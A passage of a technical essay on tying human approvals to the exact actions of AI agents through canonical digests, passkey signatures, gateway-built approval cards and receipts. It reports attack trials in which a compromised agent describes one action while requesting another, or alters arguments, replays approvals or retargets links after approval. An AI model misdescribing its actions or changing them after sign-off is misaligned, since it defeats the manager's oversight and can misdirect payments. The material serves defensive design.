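{ "amount": 4800, "payee": "Example Supplies" }
```

A person sees no difference, but the two lines have unrelated digests. RFC 8785, a specification from 2020, defines a *canonical* form for such data. It sorts the fields by name, removes optional spaces and writes every number in one fixed way. Both lines then become

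```json
{"amount":4800,"payee":"Example Supplies"}
```

and have the same digest.

RFC 8785 standardises only how data is formatted. It doesn't identify when two file paths lead to the same file, or when two tools would make the same payment. Fatmi's *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents at the moment of execution, aims to give equivalent actions the same description regardless of agent framework or protocol. This is harder because someone has to decide for each tool which differences matter.

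### The invoice from request to payment

ASU, the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built, handles the 4,800-euro transfer as follows:

1. The agent asks the gateway to pay the invoice. It holds only a session token, so it cannot pay by itself.
2. The gateway turns the request into a canonical description and computes its digest. Company policy requires approval for this amount.
3. The gateway stores the description and returns an approval identifier to the agent.
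4. The manager's phone loads the approval card from the gateway, along with a challenge that contains the digest.
5. She reads the card and approves, and her passkey signs the challenge.
6. The gateway checks the signature against her registered public key. It also checks the web origin and requires the user verification flag.
7. The agent repeats its request with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and pays from the description it stored in step 3.

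A simplified description of the payment, with line breaks for readability, might be:

```json
{
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "args": {
    "amount": "4800.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "payee_account": "ACCT-1001",
    "reference": "INV-77"
  },
  "expires_at": "2026-10-07T11:15:00Z",
  "issued_at": "2026-10-07T11:00:00Z",
  "principal": "finance-manager",
  "tool": "pay_invoice"
}
```

Call this description Δ. Its digest is

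*h* = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)),

where JCS stands for the canonical form of RFC 8785. The gateway then builds a second, smaller object:

```json
{
  "approval_id": "apr-318",
  "digest": "h",
  "grant_digest": null,
  "nonce": "n",
  "tag": "ASU-APPROVAL-v2"
}
```

Here *h* is the digest and *n* is a one-time random number, or nonce. The tag prevents confusion with signatures made for other purposes. The grant field is empty unless the manager also allows similar actions in future. The SHA-256 digest of this object's canonical form becomes the passkey's challenge. As with any passkey, the browser puts the challenge into the client data, and the authenticator signs a digest of that data. Three nested digests link the payment to the signature, so changing a single character of the payment would change what the passkey signs.

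An ordinary passkey can do all this without the signing extension that Yubico is previewing. But the authenticator never displays the challenge, so the manager depends on the web page to show her the right payment.

### Changing the payee

Suppose the payee's account becomes ACCT-2002. The outcome depends on when the change happens.

| When the account changes | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the request reaches the gateway | Every check passes, because the description, the card and the signature all contain ACCT-2002. Only the manager can stop the payment. |
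| After approval, in the agent's repeated request | The new digest differs from *h*. The gateway answers with the error `effect_mismatch` and pays nobody. |
| Between the gateway and the bank, if the bank checks approvals itself | The payment no longer matches the digest in the gateway's token, so the bank rejects it. |

The last row describes an optional mode in which the gateway issues a short-lived token instead of making the payment itself. The token contains *h* as well as its intended recipient, an expiry time and a number that the bank accepts only once.

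In the default mode, the agent doesn't need to send the payment details again. The gateway pays using its own copy, so nothing in the agent's second message can affect the amount or the account. This is simpler than checking the second message against the first, and it also works if the agent has lost track of the original details.

An honest correction also needs a new approval. If the manager notices that the invoice is really for 4,600 euros, she has to reject the request and sign a new one. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a draft protocol that stores a person's edit to an agent's work as a list of changes with a reason. This record would show an auditor why the company rejected the first request.

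### A complete description

A digest protects only what the description contains. If the description omits the payee's account, otherwise identical payments to ACCT-1001 and ACCT-2002 have the same digest, and an approval for one is valid for the other. The signature check passes in both cases because the signature matches the shared digest.

ASU tries to prevent omissions by giving each tool a closed list of permitted arguments with fixed types. It rejects a request with an unknown argument, and a payment can have only one amount and one currency. It also standardises the values. File paths become absolute, email domain names take a standard form, and the gateway stores a command as a list of separate parts instead of a line of text that another program might split differently. Tools without such a list always need approval, and the card shows a warning.

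*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) allows the description to include a digest of large content instead of the content itself, so a payment order could refer to an invoice PDF by its digest. It also requires that nothing relevant to the authority for the action be added between the approval and the action. For example, the payment software couldn't fill in a default bank account after the approval.

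The description should also state where the approval is valid. *Package approval* (2026) documents a library in the Go programming language that includes the host machine in the data the approver signs. If the signed data didn't name a destination, an approval meant for the company's test system might also work on the real one.

Some designs compute a digest of the card shown to the approver instead of the action. In the open-source project described in Bernstein's *Approval cards*, a decision must repeat the exact digest of the issued card and arrive before the card expires. This ties the decision to what the approver was given to read. It protects the action just as well only if the card includes every detail that affects the action. The digest alone also can't show who made the decision, because repeating a digest isn't a signature.

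### Number formats and ambiguous encodings

Programs that compute digests must agree on every character. Yu and colleagues describe two ways this can fail even if the digest function is perfect. Two different actions might produce the same string, so an approval for one also fits the other. Or the approver's device and the gateway might write the same action differently, so the signature no longer corresponds to what the approver reviewed.

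Simply joining fields together can produce the same string for two different actions. For example, account 12 with reference 345 and account 123 with reference 45 both become "12345". ASU avoids this by putting the parts of its challenge into named fields.

Kodathala and colleagues found a case of the second problem in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The toolkit's approval protocol, ADR 0030, specifies RFC 8785, but the code writes decimal numbers in Python's format, which gives 4800.0 where RFC 8785 requires 4800. Three of five sample numbers would have had a different digest in a checking program written in another language. Microsoft documents the difference. It would cause a program to reject a genuine approval rather than accept a false one, which is the safer error, but a company whose bank used different software could find that valid approvals failed.

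Long numbers can cause the more dangerous problem. RFC 8785 treats numbers as double-precision values, which can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵). Two 17-digit account numbers that differ only in the last digit can therefore become the same number. Developers can avoid both problems by storing account numbers as text and amounts as text or whole cents. Text also needs a fixed format, because "4800" and "4800.00" have different digests.

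### Freshness and single use

Suppose a company pays the same rent every month. If the description of a payment contains only the amount and the account, the October and November payments have the same digest, so the signature for October would also approve November's payment. A nonce makes each signature unique to one request, and an expiry time limits how long the approval stays valid.

Neither prevents the same approval from being used to pay the rent twice in October while it is still valid. To prevent that, the gateway has to record that the approval has been used, and it must check and update the record in one indivisible step. Otherwise, the gateway could receive two copies of the request at the same time and find the approval unused for both.

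The connection to the bank can also fail just after the gateway marks an approval as used. If no reply arrives, the gateway can't determine whether the payment went through. Retrying might pay the landlord twice, but not retrying might leave him unpaid. The gateway can send the approval identifier with each attempt so that the bank can recognise a repeated order, if its systems support this.

### Circumstances that change after approval

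A signed approval can permit the wrong action if the meaning of the description changes after signing. Suppose the payment order names only "Example Supplies" and the payment software looks up the account when it pays. Somebody could change the account in the supplier register after the manager approves, and the payment would go to the new account even though the digest still matched. Putting the account number in the description prevents this.

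Files have the same weakness. A symbolic link is a file that points to another file, and its target can change after approval while its name stays the same. ASU resolves symbolic links before computing the digest, but only if the program that carries out the action runs on the gateway's machine, because the gateway can't resolve links on other machines.

Company policy can change too. Schrock's (2026) draft standard for approval records includes a digest of the exact policy version in the signed data. If the company raises the required number of approvers from one to two after the manager signs, her signature does not count toward the new requirement.

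A digest cannot cover every relevant fact, such as whether a colleague has already paid the invoice by hand, so the gateway must check the invoice again just before it pays. Kodathala and colleagues cite AID-Guard, a 2026 design by Tong, Dai and Guo that rechecks both the approved request and the state of the outside service at that point.

### SUDP, ADR 0030 and ASU

None of the ideas in ASU is new, as Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge. They name SUDP and ADR 0030 as the closest earlier designs.

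SUDP stands for Secret-Use Delegation Protocol. Yu and colleagues designed it to let an agent cause an action that needs a secret, such as the password to a bank's payment interface, without ever giving the agent the secret. A separate service, the *custodian*, stores the secret in encrypted form and carries out the action. The agent proposes an operation *o*, which lists what to do, who may carry it out, when the permission expires and how many times it applies. The custodian issues a one-time number *r*, and the approver's device signs

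*c* = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)).

When the signed approval arrives, the custodian checks it in a fixed order:

1. It uses up *r*, and rejects the approval if *r* is unknown or has expired.
2. It checks the operation's expiry time and whether it is the party entitled to act.
3. It recomputes *c* from the operation it received.
4. It verifies the signature on *c*.

If somebody changes the payee along the way, the recomputed *c* is different and the signature doesn't verify. The custodian uses up *r* even if a later check fails, so nobody can retry with the same signature. The drawback is that a harmless technical error forces the manager to approve again.

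SUDP also prevents the secret from being used without approval. The approver's device sends a key along with the signature, and the custodian needs this key to decrypt the secret. An intruder who copies the custodian's stored data therefore can't pay anyone with it. In ASU, the gateway holds working credentials for the bank and is trusted to wait for approval. An intruder who took over the gateway could make unapproved payments, although the company would have no matching signatures for them.

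One SUDP signature can cover an ordered list of actions, which would suit a weekly payment run. The approver must see the whole list as one decision. Yu and colleagues also allow the approver to be another agent with its own authority, so a valid signature doesn't by itself show that a person took part.

ADR 0030, which Microsoft accepted in June 2026, ties an approval to a digest of the whole action, uses up the approval when the action runs, and blocks the action if any check fails. It also keeps a log in which each entry contains a digest of the previous one, which makes later edits visible. Kodathala and colleagues called ADR 0030 the strongest outside design they tested. When they changed an action after approval, the toolkit rejected it. But ADR 0030 does not include an approver's signature over the action, so someone outside the company has to trust the toolkit's records.

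| | SUDP | ADR 0030 | ASU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver's signature covers the action | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protection against reuse | One-time number and a signed limit on the number of uses | Approval used up when the action runs | Approval used up when the action runs |
| Approval outside the agent's machine | Required by the protocol | Left to the developer | On the approver's phone |
| Number format | Each deployment must fix one | RFC 8785, except for decimals | RFC 8785 |
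| Evidence | Written proofs, no attack experiments | Attack tests by Kodathala and colleagues | Computer-checked proofs and tests with simulated approvers |

ADR 0030's approach may be enough for a company that mainly wants to stop an agent from changing a payment after approval, but a company that expects to prove its approvals to a bank or a court needs the signature.

Yu and colleagues also compared SUDP with ten other ways of giving agents access to secrets or authority, and found that none fully tied an authorisation to one operation and only two partly did. They rated the others from public documentation and by SUDP's own definitions, so the comparison is better evidence of how rare the property is than of how well the other systems do what they were designed to do.

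### What the proofs establish

Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU with Tamarin, a program that either proves a statement about a protocol model or finds a counterexample. The proofs hold for any number of simultaneous approvals. In the model, a fully hostile agent chooses every request, sees every reply and passkey signature, and can send the gateway any message.

Tamarin returned the expected result for all 53 lemmas (formal statements to check) that the researchers wrote. Fewer than 53 of these are proven properties of ASU, because some lemmas concern six weaker designs and others deliberately omit an assumption to confirm that the property then fails.

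The main results depend on three assumptions:

- The approver decides from the gateway's description and not from the agent's own explanation.
- Only the rightful owner can register the first passkey for an account.
- The page on the phone shows the same payment whose challenge it passes to the passkey.

If all three assumptions hold, the approver agreed beforehand to every payment that runs. Even if none of them holds, an approval works at most once, because this depends only on the gateway. The registration assumption alone is enough to prove that the manager's passkey signed the digest of the payment that ran. If the manager believes a false explanation from the agent, her signature still covers the real payment, but she has agreed to something else.

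The weaker designs show what each part contributes. When the researchers removed the step that uses up an approval, approvals could be reused, but nothing else failed. Replacing the passkey with a secret key that both sides share removed only the ability to prove an approval to an outsider. A genuine approval for a whole session failed every test of whether it matched the action.

Tamarin checked a model of the design, not the gateway's roughly 5,600 lines of Python, so a programming error could still break a property that the proof establishes. The model also does not cover expiry times or the free text that an "allow similar" permission leaves open.

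### Tests and the audit of agent frameworks

In simulated trials, Kodathala and colleagues tested four kinds of change after approval: different arguments, a second use of the same approval, a permission extended to a new recipient, and a symbolic link with a new target. All four succeeded in every trial when the approval covered a session rather than an action, and none succeeded in any trial against ASU. One-time codes never stopped the changed arguments or the changed link.

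Each figure comes from only 20 trials with a simulated approver. The small sample matters little here because the result follows almost directly from the design, in which ASU pays from a stored description that the agent can't change. The trials mainly confirm that the software works as intended. The researchers built the gateway themselves and used one fixed technique per scenario, so an adversary who adapts to ASU might find a weakness they missed.

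Their audit of ten existing agent frameworks could measure action binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed.

The three that passed use different methods. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties each call to one canonical set of arguments and refuses to continue if the arguments differ. AutoGen, a multi-agent framework, runs exactly the code that the approver allowed. The Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit keeps the arguments on the server, where the agent's side cannot alter them. Google's Agent Development Kit passed in part. It rejected all five mismatched confirmations but relies on its stored session data being intact. The four that failed lacked a dependable check that the arguments at execution were the ones the approver had seen, though the researchers rated one of these gaps as minor. Another gap was still present in the framework's latest release,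 although an earlier public report had listed only older versions as affected.

Single use was measurable in seven mechanisms, and two passed. In the other five, an approval worked once in normal operation but could work again after the system restored an earlier state, because the approval had no nonce or expiry time of its own. Software that has to recover from crashes routinely restores earlier states, so an approval could be reused without an adversary.

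The audit covers what each framework offers by default. A developer can close several of these gaps by storing approvals with a nonce and letting only a trusted service resume the agent, but can easily protect one route to an action and forget another. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record published with the documentation of a website management system, describes this mistake. In one interface, the software compared a digest of what the reviewer had seen with the current state, but a second interface didn't supply the digest. The same record notes that if the software failed to save an approval, it logged a warning and continued, so it could make a destructive change without a record of who had approved it. A gateway should enforce binding at the point where the action runs, because every interface has to pass through it, and should refuse to act if it can't save the approval.

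### Approval receipts

An approval receipt is a signed record that a third party can check to see who approved which action. ASU keeps the passkey's response as a receipt. An auditor who has it, along with the description of the payment and the manager's public key, can

1. compute the digest of the description,
2. rebuild the challenge from the digest, the identifier and the nonce,
3. check that the signed client data contains this challenge and the right web origin, and
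4. verify the signature and the user verification flag.

The auditor can carry out these steps without the gateway, even if the company has shut it down. The passkey's key pair makes the record non-repudiable. If the phone and the gateway shared one secret key, either could have made the record, and the company couldn't prove to an outsider that the manager's phone did.

*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a common format. In the draft's main example, an agent asks to release a $2.4 million wire transfer, and company policy requires two approvers. Each approver signs a separate object containing the digest of the transfer, the digest of the policy, a nonce, the intended recipient of the approval and a 15-minute validity period. The agent or person who starts the action cannot approve it. In the newest format, both objects also contain the same random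 value for this attempt, so nobody can combine signatures from separate requests to reach a quorum.

The finished receipt combines these signatures with a record that the system used up the approval. It also includes a short proof that the receipt is in a log where a single signed digest covers all the entries. With suitable public keys, a third party can check all of this offline, but several important questions remain open:

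| Question | What a receipt can show offline |
|---|---|
| Did a registered key sign this exact action? | Yes |
| Did the required number of approvers sign? | Yes, if the directory lists each person only once |
| Who holds the key? | Only what the directory of approvers claims |
| Is the key still valid today? | No, this needs a current list of cancelled keys |
| Did the approval work only once? | Only in the system that recorded its use |
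| Did the payment go through? | No, this needs the bank's records |
| Did the approver understand the payment? | No |

In the July 2026 version of the draft, Schrock wrote that anyone could confirm offline that an authorised human had approved an action "exactly once". The August version withdraws this claim because a receipt can't show whether another system accepted the same approval. Preventing such reuse requires an online record that is checked by every system able to carry out the action. The August version also says that a receipt is "evidence, not authorization", so a bank still has to decide for itself whether to make the payment.

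Schrock's draft is an individual submission to the IETF that no working group has adopted, so a company that used it now would have to expect changes. Several related drafts try to fill gaps that the receipt leaves. *NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026) defines a value that anyone can recompute from the approval record and use to match that record with the action's later effects, which would help connect the manager's approval to an entry on the bank statement. *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) covers combining different kinds of receipt, because a record that a policy allowed a payment, or that a person once delegated authority to the agent, does not show that someone approved this payment.

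A receipt's signature method may also weaken while the receipt is still needed. According to Schrock's *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)* (2026), EU rules require financial firms to keep such records for five years, and some US health and securities rules require six. The draft proposes a way to keep old receipts verifiable. Companies that need their receipts for years should at least plan to renew the protection before it fails.

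### A signature and a person's consent

Suppose the company pays ACCT-2002, and the manager later says she approved a payment to ACCT-1001. The receipt contains ACCT-2002 and her signature verifies. This proves that her passkey signed that payment, so the agent can't have changed it after she approved it, but she may not have seen ACCT-2002, because the passkey would have signed the same challenge whatever the phone displayed.

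Kodathala and colleagues treat these as two separate claims. The claim about the key holds if the manager's passkey was properly registered. The claim about her consent also depends on the other two assumptions, that the page on her phone was honest and that she based her decision on the gateway's description. A receipt can't verify either assumption. A company should therefore be careful with the word "non-repudiation", because the manager could still credibly say she was misled, even though she can't credibly deny that her key signed the payment.

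Schrock's draft offers a partial remedy. The signing software can include a digest of the text it was supposed to display, and a bank can require this. A match shows that trusted software linked that text to that payment. The draft states that it doesn't prove the text appeared on the screen, that nobody had tampered with the phone, or that the approver understood and legally consented.

A company can also keep every version of its approval page. In ASU, the card depends only on the stored description and the agent's labelled explanation, so an investigator could use the saved version to reproduce the card that the manager should have seen. Her claim that she was misled becomes less plausible if the card displayed the account number prominently. If the number was hard to notice below the agent's explanation, the company has found a fault in the card that a signature would not have revealed.

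## What does the approver see, and who writes it?

A manager can believe she approved a payment to ACCT-1001 when her passkey signed one to ACCT-2002. An old rule for electronic signatures, "what you see is what you sign", is meant to prevent this by requiring the signer to see exactly what the signature covers. Kodathala and colleagues point out that the rule fails whenever the party that controls the display benefits from a mismatch. The usual remedy is a *trusted path*, in which only trusted code handles the information between the signed data and the screen.

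An ordinary passkey doesn't satisfy the rule, because the authenticator never displays the challenge it signs. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft standard for online payments, gives three reasons not to put payment details in the challenge. The challenge exists to stop people from reusing old signatures, and each bank would have to invent its own format for any other data in it. Regulators may also want evidence that the payer saw the details, and no standard requires browsers to show what a challenge contains. The ASU gateway accepts these drawbacks to work with existing passkeys.

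Adding approvers doesn't help if they all see the same false display. In February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributes the theft to North Korea (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). Bybit required at least three people to approve the transfer, but Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) report in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the approvers' screens showed false information about the transfer, and they authorised the theft without knowing it.

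### Displays outside the agent's control

Secure Payment Confirmation moves the display from the web page to the browser. When the manager pays in an online shop, the shop gives her browser the bank's challenge, the payee and the amount. The browser opens its own confirmation window, which code on the shop's page cannot bypass. If she agrees, the browser adds the details to the client data and her passkey signs a digest of the result. The shop forwards the signature to the bank, which has to compare the signed details with the transaction it is about to authorise.

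The bank needs to compare the signed details with the ones it received for the purchase, because the shop supplies the details that the browser shows. A dishonest shop could tell the bank that the purchase costs $100 and have the browser show $1. The signed data would then contain $1, so a bank that checks it would notice the difference.

The method suits shopping better than supplier invoices. The signed data has fields for the total, the payee's name and web origin, and the payer's card or account, but none for the payee's account number. It also has no way to describe an email or the deletion of a folder.

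The standard was still a draft on 2 July 2026, and it cannot advance until two independent implementations work together. Web Platform DX's *Secure payment confirmation* lists support in Chrome and Edge but not in Firefox or Safari. Chrome and Edge share an engine, so they are unlikely to count as independent.

It also doesn't yet let the manager see a payment on her laptop and sign it with her phone. At a July meeting of the group that writes the standard, Stephen McGruer of Google explained that the browser must detect in advance whether a usable passkey exists, and often cannot do so when the passkey is on another device. According to the minutes of W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026), he proposed that browsers could keep a record of such passkeys after their first use, or offer them in a fallback window. The manager can complete the whole payment in Chrome on her phone, but if she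 uses the laptop where the agent runs, she depends on a browser that the agent may control.

Letting the phone sign would not be enough by itself, because the laptop's browser would still assemble the data. In the W3C group's March minutes, one participant noted that the authenticator has no place for payment details in this arrangement and that banks worry about a hijacked browser. He suggested that the phone display the payment and create the signed object itself. That would come much closer to the old rule, but it was only an idea for discussion.

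Some phones can already protect a confirmation against tampering by their own operating system. Android 9 introduced an interface for this, Protected Confirmation, in 2018. Secure hardware takes over the screen, displays a short text and signs it only if the owner confirms. Apps have to check for the necessary hardware because not every Android phone has it. The app also supplies the text, so a false description from the agent would appear on the protected screen unless the gateway wrote the text instead.

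Owners of cryptocurrency often use a hardware wallet, a small device that holds their keys and has its own screen. A compromised computer cannot change what that screen shows, but the owner still has to read and understand it. According to *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026), which covers software wallets as well as hardware ones, most mainstream wallets show items such as a token symbol, an address or an amount, which may not be enough for users to understand what they are authorising. The paper calls approval without understanding "blind signing" and describes it as a major route for fraud. Bybit's signers had hardware wallets, but Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports a claim that they approved the transfer without checking the full details on those devices.

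### The invoice payment as a card

A gateway can provide a trustworthy description without new hardware or a new browser standard. It can draw the approval card from the action it has stored. A simplified card in the style of ASU might look like this:

```text
PAY 4800.00 EUR to "ACCT-1001"              [pay_invoice]

Target         "ACCT-1001"

Arguments      (names from the agent, values as executed)
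  arg.amount          "4800.00"     [amount]
  arg.currency        "EUR"         [currency]
  arg.payee_account   "ACCT-1001"   [account]
  arg.reference       "INV-77"      [text]

Requested by   invoice-agent, for finance-manager
Expires        7 October 2026, 11:15 UTC

Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED, may be false)
  "Paying Example Supplies for invoice 77."
```

The design follows several rules:

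- Build the card from the action and never from the agent's text. Everything above the explanation comes from the stored description, so the agent can change it only by requesting a different action.
- Quote each value and show its type. Quotation marks show where a value begins and ends, and the type distinguishes the word "true" from a yes-or-no setting. Two different actions must never produce identical cards.
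- Make hidden characters visible. Some characters are blank, and others change the order in which text appears. ASU marks them, replaces long blank stretches with a count, and shortens long values with a warning and a button to expand them.
- List every recipient in the title. If an email to the manager's boss also has a blind copy to an outsider, both addresses belong there.
- Keep names chosen by the agent away from the gateway's own labels. The prefix "arg." prevents an argument called "Verified" from looking like a check that the gateway performed.
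- Keep the agent's explanation in a separate box labelled untrusted. ASU also collapses this box until the approver opens it.

Existing systems often lack these protections. When Kodathala and colleagues tested the form questions in the Model Context Protocol's Python toolkit, the approver received identical requests for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another. The protocol directs sensitive requests to its URL mode rather than to forms. Of the ten agent frameworks in their audit, only OpenClaw came with a card that marks invisible characters and limits length. The others that pass structured arguments leave the display to each developer.

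Google's Agent Payments Protocol ties a payment to a merchant's identifier, but its sample card shows a name that the merchant chose. Two merchants with the same name could therefore look identical to the approver, even though the signature would distinguish them.

The invoice card has the opposite problem. It shows the account that will receive the money, but "Example Supplies" appears only in the agent's explanation. A manager who doesn't know her suppliers' account numbers will probably look for the name in that explanation, which she shouldn't rely on. The gateway could look up the account in the company's supplier register and print the registered name next to the number. The agent must not be able to edit that register. The name should also go into the stored description so that the manager's signature covers it.

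With that addition, a request to pay ACCT-2002 would look suspicious even if the agent still claimed to be paying Example Supplies. The title would show the new account with a different name or none, and ASU can add a warning when an account has never received a payment.

### Agent-written and gateway-written cards

In their AgentDojo trials, Kodathala and colleagues also measured how much it matters who writes the card's text. The compromised agent described the action its user wanted while requesting a different one. One of the two relevant simulated approvers compares the card with the user's task, and the other believes any agent-written text on the card.

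The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Type of task | Agent-written card, either approver | Gateway card, comparing approver | Gateway card, trusting approver | Gateway card without explanation, trusting approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 46% | 0% | 46% | 2% |
| Travel | 30% | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| Banking | 67% | 0% | 67% | 1% |
| Slack messaging | 80% | 19% | 80% | 20% |
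| All tasks | 54% | 3% | 54% | 5% |

For the comparing approver, replacing the agent's card with the gateway's reduced successful attacks from 54% to 3%. The remaining 3% were all actions that policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page during a Slack task, so no card could have stopped them. The 95% confidence intervals are fairly wide, at 42% to 65% for the agent's card and 0% to 11% for the gateway's.

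The comparing approver notices every difference the card reveals, so the drop from 54% to 3% is evidence that the gateway's card contains the information needed to refuse these attacks and the agent's card doesn't. The drop doesn't estimate how many attacks a finance manager would catch.

The better card did not help the trusting approver, because it still included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation reduced successful attacks from 54% to 5% (interval 1% to 13%). An "untrusted" label made no difference to this approver by definition, but real people may take more notice of it. Still, many people would find one friendly sentence easier to read than a list of arguments.

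A manager would probably behave like each of these approvers some of the time. Let *q* be the share of cards on which she relies on the agent's explanation, and suppose that she compares the rest perfectly. Attacks then succeed at a rate of

0.54*q* + 0.03(1 − *q*).

If *q* is 30%, the rate is about 18%. If the gateway removes the explanation, 0.05 replaces 0.54 and the rate falls to about 4%. Nobody measured *q*, so 30% is only an illustration. But without the explanation, the rate hardly depends on *q*, which is a strong reason to leave the explanation out of cards for large payments. However, the agent may have a legitimate reason to give, such as an agreed deposit that makes this invoice larger than usual. The company could keep that reason in the invoice record, where the manager can look it up separately. The explanation hardly affected language models that judged similar cards, but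 that is weak evidence about people.

The approver that reads only the prominent fields is less accurate. Kodathala and colleagues assumed that it overlooks a changed name before the @ sign of an email address 20% of the time, but a plainly different domain only 5% of the time. In a separate scripted test where the agent lied about an email, the attack succeeded in all 20 trials with the agent's card and in 10% with the gateway's card. These rates depend partly on the assumed probabilities, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

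### The Verifiable Action Card

A gateway works well when the agent calls defined tools such as "pay invoice". Some agents instead fill in forms and press buttons on websites, as a person would. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) proposes a card for these *agentic browsers*.

They start from the premise that the website chooses a button's label, which may not match what the button does. A confirmation that repeats the label also repeats any falsehood in it. Before the agent submits a form, trusted code in the browser therefore reads the form itself, including any fields hidden from view, and extracts the destination, recipient, amount and any file to upload. The browser shows these in its own interface, outside the web page, with refusal as the default.

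The browser also checks where the details came from. It marks the action as higher risk if

- the amount does not appear in the user's instruction,
- the recipient is external and the instruction names neither the address nor its domain, or
- the user asked only for information and the agent is trying to submit something.

A lower-risk action needs only one tap. When the browser sends the form, it compares the outgoing recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops if either has changed.

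Irshad and colleagues tested the card in a working browser with 13 attack scenarios and 11 legitimate ones. Their main results cover 293 trials with five language models:

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Text taken from the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

A confirmation with untrustworthy text was barely better than no confirmation. This result agrees with the AgentDojo results and comes from live models using web pages, not from replayed tool calls. Two of the five models supplied 248 of the 293 trials, so there is little evidence about the other three.

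Software stood in for the human here as well, and it refused every action that the card marked as higher risk. The zero therefore shows that the browser flagged or blocked every attack the agents attempted, but not that people would heed the flags. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a study with human participants.

The card also never caused the simulated user to refuse a legitimate task, but the test pages made this easy because they either involved no outside recipient or used a recipient and amount the user had named. An instruction to "pay this week's invoices" names neither. The amounts would come from the invoices, so the browser would mark every payment as higher risk, including the genuine payment of 4,800 euros to Example Supplies. A user who followed the simulated rule would refuse them all. For such tasks, the browser would need to compare payments with a trusted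 source such as the supplier register, not just with the user's instruction.

The two designs also protect against different things. The Verifiable Action Card defends against a hostile web page and a misled model, but it assumes the browser and computer have not been compromised. It uses no second device and produces no signature that a bank could check later. A company could use the card when an agent works on ordinary websites, and require a gateway with signed approval for payments above a certain amount.

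### Cards that are too long or too technical

Critics could fairly object that few managers will read a full card. An email may be several pages long, and a computer command may mean nothing to the approver. A card showing only the payee and amount would be much quicker to read.

Kodathala and colleagues tested a short card like this. When the agent described its actions truthfully and the approver was the one that reads prominent fields, 20% of attacks succeeded with the short card and 6% with the full one. Much of the difference came from actions other than payments, because the short card left out an email's subject, text and additional recipients. The gateway still tied the signature to every argument, so the approver signed details that the card did not show.

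For bank payments, a short card may be enough. In the tests where the agent lied, the comparing approver let through 1% of attacks on banking tasks with the short card and none with the full one. Across all tasks, the trusting approver let through 18% of attacks with the short card and 54% with the full one, because the short card had no room for the agent's explanation. Shortening a card can therefore improve it if the designer removes the agent's text first and keeps the details that determine what the action does. For a payment, these are the amount and the account. For an email, they include every recipient and the attachments.

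A full card can also emphasize some details over others. ASU puts the action and all its targets in the title, then shows warnings such as a first-time recipient, and keeps long values collapsed. The manager can decide most invoices from the first few lines and open the rest of the card when something looks odd. She might miss an important detail in a part she didn't open, so ASU adds a warning whenever it shortens a value.

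Approvers need technical details translated into plain language, and trusted code can do some of this. ASU sorts actions into classes such as pay, send and delete, so the title can begin with an ordinary verb. The gateway could also show that an amount is three times the supplier's usual invoice. These translations need as much testing as the signature checks, because a mistake in one would mislead every approver in the same way.

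Irshad and colleagues cite research that found people ignore computer security warnings they see too often or don't understand, and respond better to clear, specific and accurate ones. These findings support plain wording and fewer prominent warnings. But neither their study nor the one by Kodathala and colleagues tested a card on people, so there is no measurement yet of how much a busy manager will read on a phone.

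Some actions are hard for an approver to understand however well the card presents them. If an agent wants to run a program it has just written, ASU can show the code and flag it, but a finance manager still can't judge what it will do. The company can send such requests to an engineer. It can also give the invoice agent a "pay invoice" tool instead of a general command line, so that everything the agent can request fits on a card the manager understands.

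## When should an agent stop and ask, and what can be approved in advance?

An approval card interrupts the manager even if she understands it immediately. If the invoice agent showed her one for every email it drafted and every file it saved, she would spend her day approving trivial actions. The company therefore has to decide which actions the agent should ask her about.

### The value of a question

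Let *L* be the loss if an action is wrong, *p* the probability that it is wrong, and *d* the probability that the approver notices. Let *c* be the cost of asking, which includes the approver's time and any delay. The agent should ask when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

For the 4,800-euro invoice, suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the payment is wrong and an 80% chance that the manager notices if it is. The question is then worth

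0.001 × 0.8 × 4,800 = 3.84 euros.

If she needs thirty seconds and her time costs the company 60 euros an hour, asking costs 50 cents, so the agent should ask. With the same figures, the smallest payment worth asking about is 0.50 / (0.001 × 0.8) = 625 euros. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on *p*, which few companies know. If only one payment in 10,000 is wrong, the threshold rises to 6,250 euros and the agent should pay the invoice without asking.

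The formula also leaves out whether the company can undo the action, so *L* should be the loss that remains after the company has tried to repair the damage. A deleted folder with a good backup takes an hour to restore, but nobody can take back an email that 3,000 customers have read. An average also understates a loss that the company could not survive.

The formula also treats *p* as an accident rate, but an attacker who can guess the rules will choose actions that nobody reviews. A threshold of 625 euros makes payments of 600 euros more attractive to a thief, so *p* depends partly on the policy. The company therefore also needs to know the most it could lose through unreviewed actions.

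The third is the effect of each question on the next one. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and the manager answers 20 questions a day about payments of 4,800 euros and catches 80% of the wrong ones. The company adds 20 questions a day about payments of 500 euros, and her catch rate falls to 70% for all of them. The new questions prevent an expected loss of 20 × 0.001 × 0.7 × 500 = 7.00 euros a day, but the lower catch rate on the old ones adds an expected loss of 20 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 4,800 = 9.60 euros, so the company is 2.60 euros a day worse off even before counting the cost of her time.

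### Common triggers

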